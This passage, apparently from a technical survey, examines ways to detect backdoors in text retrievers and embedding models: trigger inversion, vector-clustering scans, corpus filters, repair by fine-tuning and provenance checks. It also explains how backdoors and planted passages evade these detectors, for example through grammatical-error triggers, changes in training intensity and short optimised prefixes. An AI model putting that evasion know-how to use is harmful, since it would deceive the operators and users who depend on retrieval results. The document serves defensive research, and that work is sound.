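The table shows what each test is likely to detect. "Live" means that the test works only on a triggered query that has already arrived. Several entries are judgements based on how the tests work, because no study has run all the tests on the same retrievers.

| Test | Rare token, such as "cf" | Common word, such as "author" | Topic, such as nutrition | Grammatical errors |
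|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing | No, since no test query contains it | Yes, with a few hundred examples | Yes, if the test set covers the topic | Only if the queries contain natural errors |
| Insertion | Yes, with a full vocabulary sweep | Yes | Partly, if a candidate comes close to the topic | Yes, with a closely matched reference |
| Paraphrasing | Live, if the rewriter drops the token | Live, but may keep or add the word | No | Live, and very effective |
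| Masking | Live, for a single token | Live, for a single word | Weak if several words signal the topic | Probably weak if a query has several errors |
| Top-k instability | Live, untested | Live, unless the attacker hides it | Untested | Untested |

A tester with a limited budget would do best to start with insertion, the only test in the table that covers rare tokens in advance and also works for common words. Slicing is worth adding for topics, because a group of real questions about nutrition represents the topic better than a single nutrition word inserted into an unrelated query.

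Some backdoors would pass every test in the table. Dai and colleagues' edited retriever responds to one particular question, so a tester would need to include that question or a close variant. Inserting single words into other queries wouldn't trigger the backdoor, and a group of one question is far too small for slicing.

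## Can inspecting the model, the corpus and their origin expose it?

Inspection can expose some backdoors that benchmark scores miss, but it can rarely establish whether a retriever has one. Methods that examine a retriever's vectors can identify triggered queries well, but the main test of these methods on retrievers included no clean retriever for comparison. Filters on the collection catch crude planted passages but miss natural-looking ones. Checking where a file came from takes little effort and works well against a swapped file, but it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

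### Unusual groups of query vectors

A benchmark run discards the query vectors after ranking passages, but anyone who runs the model locally can keep them and look for a group of queries that the model treats differently. Xu and colleagues adapted two such methods from research on classifiers and ran them on the same 1,000 MuSiQue questions as the query-side tests described earlier. Neither method requires knowing the trigger, which was "author" and occurs in 30 of the questions.

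Spectral Signatures subtracts the average query vector from every query's vector, then finds the one direction $v$ along which the results vary most. Each query's score is its squared distance along that direction:

$$\text{score}(q) = \big((E_q(q)-\text{average vector})^{\top}v\big)^2$$

If a backdoor pushes triggered queries to an unusual place, that push should cause much of the variation, and the triggered queries should get the highest scores.

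Activation Clustering compresses each query's vector to at most 50 numbers, then assigns the query to whichever of two groups has the nearer centre. It treats the smaller group as suspicious, on the assumption that triggered queries are rare. A query scores higher the closer it is to the smaller group's centre and the further it is from the other group's.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion looks for a candidate trigger without needing any triggered queries. The tester uses the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, to construct an input that acts like a trigger.

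Neural Cleanse looks for backdoors in image classifiers. For each category, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put every image in that category. If one category needs a much smaller patch than the others, an attacker has probably planted a backdoor that targets it.

PICCOLO applies the idea to text classifiers. Gradients can't guide a search over words directly, because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". PICCOLO therefore searches over a continuous encoding of words, then examines how strongly the words it finds influence the model.

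A retriever has no categories, so Xu and colleagues search for a disturbance instead. They look for one artificial token, $u$, that moves the query vectors of the suspect as far as possible when placed in front of the query, but moves those of a clean reference much less:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \text{movement in suspect} - 0.5\times\text{movement in reference}$$

$$\text{movement} = 1-\cos(\text{vector without } u,\ \text{vector with } u)$$

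A query is then suspicious if it contains a word whose token vector resembles $u$. Xu and colleagues run this procedure separately for Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO, so the two results are nearly repeat measurements.

The search used 3,840 queries (120 steps of 32), compared with 600,000 for the vocabulary sweep described earlier. If $u$ lies close to a real word, a tester can insert that word into ordinary queries and see whether the results get much worse. Finding a one-word trigger this way would take little compute, but Xu and colleagues don't report how often the search recovered "author".

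### How well these methods worked on retrievers

For each method, Xu and colleagues drew 128 questions at random, used them to find the direction, the groups or the artificial token, and scored the other 872. They repeated this 200 times. The table gives the AUROC's average distance from chance, which can be at most 50 points. The last column uses the same rough conversion as before, with false alarms on 5% of clean queries.

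| Method | Access needed | Untargeted backdoor | Targeted backdoor | Triggered queries caught out of 30, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Query vectors | 46.53 | 40.39 | about 25 |
| Activation Clustering | Query vectors | 41.22 | 35.29 | about 18 |
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and a clean reference | 38.23 | 24.98 | about 15 |
| PICCOLO | Weights and a clean reference | 39.99 | 26.72 | about 17 |

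Spectral Signatures did best, but on the untargeted backdoor it beat top-k instability, which needs only the retrieved passages, by less than two points. All four methods did worse on the targeted backdoor. Xu and colleagues also found that an attacker can weaken these signals without disabling the backdoor.

The averages also overstate the usefulness of methods that sometimes rank queries the wrong way round. On the targeted backdoor, Activation Clustering had an average AUROC of 68.14 and an average distance from 50 of 35.29, so its average AUROC would have been 85.29 if triggered queries had always received the higher scores. It must therefore have given them the lower scores in roughly a quarter of the runs, probably because they fell into the larger group. An operator who doesn't know which queries contain the trigger can't tell when this has happened.

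Part of the signal may not come from the backdoor. Questions with "author" are mostly about books, and a clean retriever might group them together too. Xu and colleagues' TriviaQA results give some reason to suspect this. Only 8 of those 1,000 questions contain "author", so about a third of the 128-question samples would have contained none. Spectral Signatures still averaged 44.29 points from chance. Even if it had scored a perfect 50 on every sample with an "author" question, it must have averaged about 33 on the rest. So questions without the trigger were enough to find a direction that separates "author" questions from others. Either the backdoor changed how the model handles related questions, or the original E5 already had such a direction. Running the same test on the original E5 would show which, but Xu and colleagues don't report doing so.

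As with the query-side tests, these figures measure how well a method separates queries within one retriever. Every retriever has a direction of greatest variation and a smaller group, so finding them is not evidence of tampering. Trigger inversion comes closer to showing whether the model is backdoored, because the tester can check whether the suspect reacts to the artificial token far more than a clean reference model does. But most people who download a retriever don't have a clean reference model.

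### Detectors built for embedding models

In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) show why scanners for classifiers don't carry over to embedding models. They backdoored an image encoder so that any image with the trigger received nearly the same vector as a picture of the digit one. They then trained three classifiers on top of it and scanned each with Neural Cleanse. It flagged the digit classifier, which had an anomaly score of 2.18 against a threshold of 2. It missed the backdoor in the other two, for everyday objects and traffic signs, which scored 1.23 and 1.49, because neither had a category for the attacker's target. These scanners also need a classifier to scan, which a retriever doesn't have.

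Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, searches for the smallest patch that makes the vectors of unrelated images nearly identical. In one backdoored encoder, the average cosine similarity between random images was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29. A clean encoder therefore needs a much larger patch to produce the same effect, and DECREE uses the size of the patch to judge whether an encoder is backdoored. Feng and colleagues tested it on 444 image encoders and report consistently high accuracy, but the method relies on blending pixels and doesn't apply to text.

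AMDET, from *Assimilation Matters* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), is the published detector closest to what a buyer of a retriever needs. It scans the text encoders of models such as CLIP, which place images and captions in a shared vector space. *Assimilation Matters* reports that when a caption contains the trigger, the vectors of all its tokens become alike, with an average similarity of about 0.8, because the model's attention concentrates on the trigger. AMDET therefore searches for an artificial token that makes a caption's token vectors alike, moves the caption's own vector away from its original position, and affects a trusted model of the same family differently. The tester needs the suspect model's weights, the trusted model and about 4,000 ordinary texts, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the training data.

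Wang and colleagues also found such a token in OpenAI's official CLIP model, which nobody had backdoored. To tell natural weak spots from planted ones, they check how the search's loss changes around the token. The loss forms a smooth, symmetrical bowl in backdoored models but is irregular in clean ones.

In tests on 1,800 clean models and 1,800 backdoored ones with triggers of 1 to 15 tokens, AMDET caught 89% of the backdoored models, and 92% of the models it flagged were backdoored. A scan averaged about five and a half minutes on one graphics card. When the attacker trained the model to hide the similarity between tokens, AMDET still caught at least 96%. Without the trusted model, it caught none.

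Half of the test models had backdoors, a far higher share than a buyer would face. The published precision and recall imply that AMDET wrongly flagged about 156 of the clean models, or 9%. In the earlier example of 10,000 downloadable models, 10 of which have a backdoor, it would catch about 9 of the 10 but also flag about 870 clean ones. A flag would help in choosing which models to examine more closely, but it would not be enough to accuse a publisher.

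*LMSanitator* (2023) applies a similar approach to pretrained language models. It searches for abnormal output vectors that an attacker has tied to triggers. If it finds any, an operator can compare the model's output for each new input with those vectors.

All three methods look for a trigger that sends every input to much the same place. The targeted backdoor of Xu and colleagues fits that description, because it returns the Pavia Cathedral article for every "author" question. Their untargeted backdoor fits less well, because it trains each question towards a different irrelevant passage. A trigger made of grammatical errors has no single token to recover, and an edit that responds to one question has no trigger that works on others. None of the three studies tested a model that matches questions with passages, so the methods' accuracy on retrievers is unknown.

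### Detectors can fail on backdoors trained differently

A detector's accuracy is a benchmark score, and the choice of test models can make it misleading. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) first ran three detectors on 140 text classifiers from TrojAI, a standard backdoor detection competition. Two detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion. The third is a meta-classifier, a model trained on the weight statistics of 100 other models, half backdoored.

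| Detector | Clean models correctly passed | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta-classifier | 100% | 69% |

Yan and colleagues then trained their own backdoored classifiers, varying how intensively each model learned the backdoor. They made 18 comparisons across two datasets, three kinds of trigger and the three detectors. Training the backdoor less than usual made it harder to detect in 12 of them, and so did training it more. In the worst case, on a hate-speech dataset, the meta-classifier went from detecting every backdoored model to detecting none.

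In the case they examined closely, a lightly trained model responded only weakly to its own trigger, so a search could reach the trigger without identifying it. A heavily trained model responded to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar inputs, so the search had nothing to guide it towards the trigger. Heavy training also changed the weights so much that the model no longer resembled those the meta-classifier was trained on.

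A detector that works on one kind of backdoor can also fail on another. BEAT, a detector for language models, had an average AUROC of 99.6% on backdoors that switch off a model's safety training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to six models whose backdoors change a classification instead, and its AUROC was high for only one, at 92.6%.

Both studies concern language models rather than retrievers, and Yan and colleagues used only one, fairly small model. But the evidence on retrievers is even more limited. Xu and colleagues trained each of their backdoors with one fixed recipe, and an attacker could use a different one.

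### Filters on the collection

Public benchmarks don't cover the operator's own collection, so inspecting that collection can reveal planted passages that no public score reflects. Some filters need only the text, while others need the retriever's passage vectors.

One common filter uses a language model to measure how natural each passage is. For a passage of $n$ tokens, $t_1$ to $t_n$, the score is the average log-likelihood:

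$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Some attackers build a passage by using the retriever's gradients to swap in tokens that raise the passage's similarity to the target queries. The result often reads as gibberish and gets a very low score from a language model. Long and colleagues used GPT-2 to score 210,000 ordinary Wikipedia passages, 10 passages made with gradients, and 100 of their own passages, which contained grammatical errors. The scores of the passages made with gradients were clearly separate from the rest, while those of the passages with grammatical errors overlapped with the scores of ordinary Wikipedia text.

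Another filter looks at the length, or norm, of a passage's vector. With the inner product as the measure of similarity,

$$s(q,p) = \lVert E_q(q)\rVert\,\lVert E_p(p)\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A passage meant to rank highly for all sorts of queries can't point towards all of them, so its vector has to be unusually long. At an angle of 60° to a query vector of length 1, a passage vector of length 1 scores 0.5 and one of length 3 scores 1.5. Xue and colleagues point out that a trigger-conditioned passage has no need for this, because it only has to match queries that already resemble each other. They found that the norms of their passages did not stand out, and Long and colleagues found the same for theirs. The filter is also useless for systems that rank by cosine similarity, since length has no effect there.

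Xue and colleagues used gradients to make the passages they planted, but these passed the likelihood filter too. Each begins with a short optimised string, followed by a much longer stretch of fluent text. If the string has 20 tokens with an average log-likelihood of −9 and the rest has 180 tokens at −3, the whole passage averages −3.6, which is unlikely to look odd. Scoring only the least natural stretch of each passage would give −9. This might catch such passages, but it would also flag formulas, tables and lists of foreign names.

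A filter for a large collection also needs a very low false-alarm rate. The full MS MARCO collection has 8.8 million passages, so a filter that wrongly flags one clean passage in a thousand would produce 8,800 false alarms in a search for ten planted passages. Xue et al. and Long et al. both show their results as charts and don't give false-alarm rates.

Grammar checking is an obvious way to look for Long and colleagues' passages, which have errors in up to 10% of their words. They don't try it on the collection, and argue that a victim wouldn't know which kind of trigger to look for. A passage with that many mistakes should stand out to a grammar checker in an edited encyclopedia, but not in a collection of forum posts or customer emails, where many other passages would have errors too.

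Cheng and colleagues suggest looking for clusters of passages. Passages planted for the same trigger have to lie near the same queries, so they should also lie near one another. But clean collections are also full of clusters, such as near-identical product pages and successive versions of the same document, and an attacker who plants a single passage leaves no cluster.

*TRIS*, by Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), checks only the passages that a query retrieves. A second, independent embedding model regroups them, a filter checks the text for signs of an attack, and a language model checks whether the passages are consistent. A passage tuned to fool one embedding model often does not fool another, as Chaudhari and colleagues also found. With Contriever returning 50 passages per query, the attack's success rate fell from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from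 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. Against passages made with gradients, the rate on Natural Questions fell from about 74% to 27.8%. These attacks planted false information without a hidden trigger, so the figures may not hold for trigger-conditioned passages. Like masking and paraphrasing, TRIS can detect an attack only after a triggered query arrives.

In case (c), where the attacker alters only the weights, inspecting the collection cannot reveal the backdoor because every passage is genuine, including the article on Pavia Cathedral.

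### Repairing the retriever as a test

A buyer could also try to remove a backdoor by training the retriever further on clean data, then run a benchmark to check that the model still works. Xu and colleagues tried this on their untargeted E5 backdoor, using 27,500 clean training pairs for between 5 and 30 passes over the data. They also tried pruning the model before the clean training, by setting the smallest 30% of the weights in most layers to zero. For each method, the table shows the version with the highest F1 on triggered questions, the most favourable result for the repair.

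| Retriever | HotpotQA, clean F1 | HotpotQA, triggered F1 | TriviaQA, clean F1 | TriviaQA, triggered F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 53.99 | 25.62 | 72.35 | 46.71 |
| After clean fine-tuning | 55.51 | 25.46 | 70.62 | 47.50 |
| After pruning and clean fine-tuning | 54.16 | 25.52 | 71.74 | 47.64 |

On HotpotQA, clean fine-tuning raised the clean F1 to 55.51, the same as the original E5 before tampering. But the F1 on triggered questions was 25.46, slightly lower than before the fine-tuning. Good clean scores after a repair therefore don't show whether the backdoor is gone, though a buyer who saw only those scores would probably conclude that the repair had worked.

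A backdoor probably survives clean fine-tuning for the same reason it survives its own training. Clean fine-tuning lowers the loss on clean queries, which is already low, and few of those queries contain the trigger, so hardly anything in the data penalises the retriever for mishandling triggered ones. A buyer who knew the trigger could add triggered queries paired with their correct passages, but would then no longer need the test.

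Xu and colleagues also adapted a defence that plants a known backdoor and then trains it away, in the hope that the unknown one will disappear with it. They tried it on the targeted E5 backdoor. In one version, the known backdoor worked on all 512 sampled examples after planting and on none after removal. But the "author" backdoor survived, and the F1 on triggered questions did not improve on either dataset. Removing a known backdoor is therefore no evidence that the repair has removed any other.

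### Where the weights and the passages came from

Checks on origin don't depend on how a backdoor behaves, so they can work even when every behavioural test fails. The edit by Dai and colleagues, which responds to one particular question, lowers nDCG by a fraction of a point and would pass all the query-side tests. But it alters the weights, and any such change produces a different checksum, a short string computed from the file's contents. If an honest publisher has posted the checksum and someone else swaps the file, the downloader can detect the swap in seconds.

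A digital signature also proves who signed the file, since only the holder of a secret key can produce it. Neither a checksum nor a signature shows that the publisher is honest or that its training data was clean.

| Check | What it assures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum from the publisher | The file is the one the publisher released | Whether that file has a backdoor |
| Signed checkpoint | The holder of a known key released the file | Whether the signer, or the signer's data, is trustworthy |
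| Record of the training data | Others can inspect the data or train their own model on it | Whether the record is complete, and whether the weights came from that data |
| Retraining from a trusted base | No outsider has altered the weights since the base model | Whether the base or the new training data is poisoned |
| Source and date of each passage | The operator can trace and remove a planted passage | Whether the source itself is reliable |

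A record of the training data is most useful against poisoned data. Long and colleagues put errors into both the query and the passage in 20% of the training pairs, so a random sample of 100 pairs would contain about 20 altered ones. Even at 5%, the lowest share they tried, there would be about 5. Errors in the queries could look like ordinary typing mistakes, but Wikipedia passages rarely have an error in one word out of ten, so a careful reader could well notice the altered ones. However, Wang and colleagues note that the data used to train or fine-tune a model is usually private. Feng and colleagues add that someone with all the data could train a clean encoder instead of scanning the suspect one, but this works only if the data is clean.

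Confirming that a set of weights came from the recorded data is harder. Even without tampering, training runs with different seeds produce different weights, so retraining won't reproduce the published weights unless the publisher also records the seed, the software and often the hardware.

Retraining from a trusted base protects against a malicious supplier, but not against poisoned data like that used by Long and colleagues. The base model also needs to be clean. The study of code encoders described earlier found that backdoors in a base model can survive fine-tuning. Retraining also costs more than downloading a finished retriever.

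A buyer who has both the suspect model and its claimed base model can also compare their weights. Full fine-tuning normally changes nearly every weight a little, whereas Liu and colleagues' edit changed only 1.58% of the weights in Qwen3. If a supplier describes an ordinary fine-tune but the differences are confined to a few small blocks, the supplier should explain the mismatch. Differences spread across the whole model would not rule out a backdoor, since an attacker can also plant one by full fine-tuning.

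Public model hubs record only part of a model's origin. Hugging Face, the best-known one, stores each model in a version-controlled repository, lists a checksum for large files and scans uploads for malware. Those scans look for harmful code, whereas a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers in a weight file. Signing changes is optional, and uploaders write the model's description themselves, including any account of the training data. A downloader can therefore usually confirm that a file has not changed since its upload, and often which account uploaded it, but not how the model was trained.

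The collection needs its own record of where documents came from, because attackers can plant passages through public sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Searching only documents from a closed source, such as a company's own manuals, keeps out most of these attackers but doesn't protect against a backdoor that works through the model's weights alone.

People who use someone else's search service can check even less, because they have no file to examine and often aren't told which embedding model the service runs. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) studies how to identify the model from query results alone. This could expose a service that runs a different model from the one it advertises, but probably not one that runs a backdoored copy of the advertised model, because the copy returns nearly the same passages as the original for clean queries.
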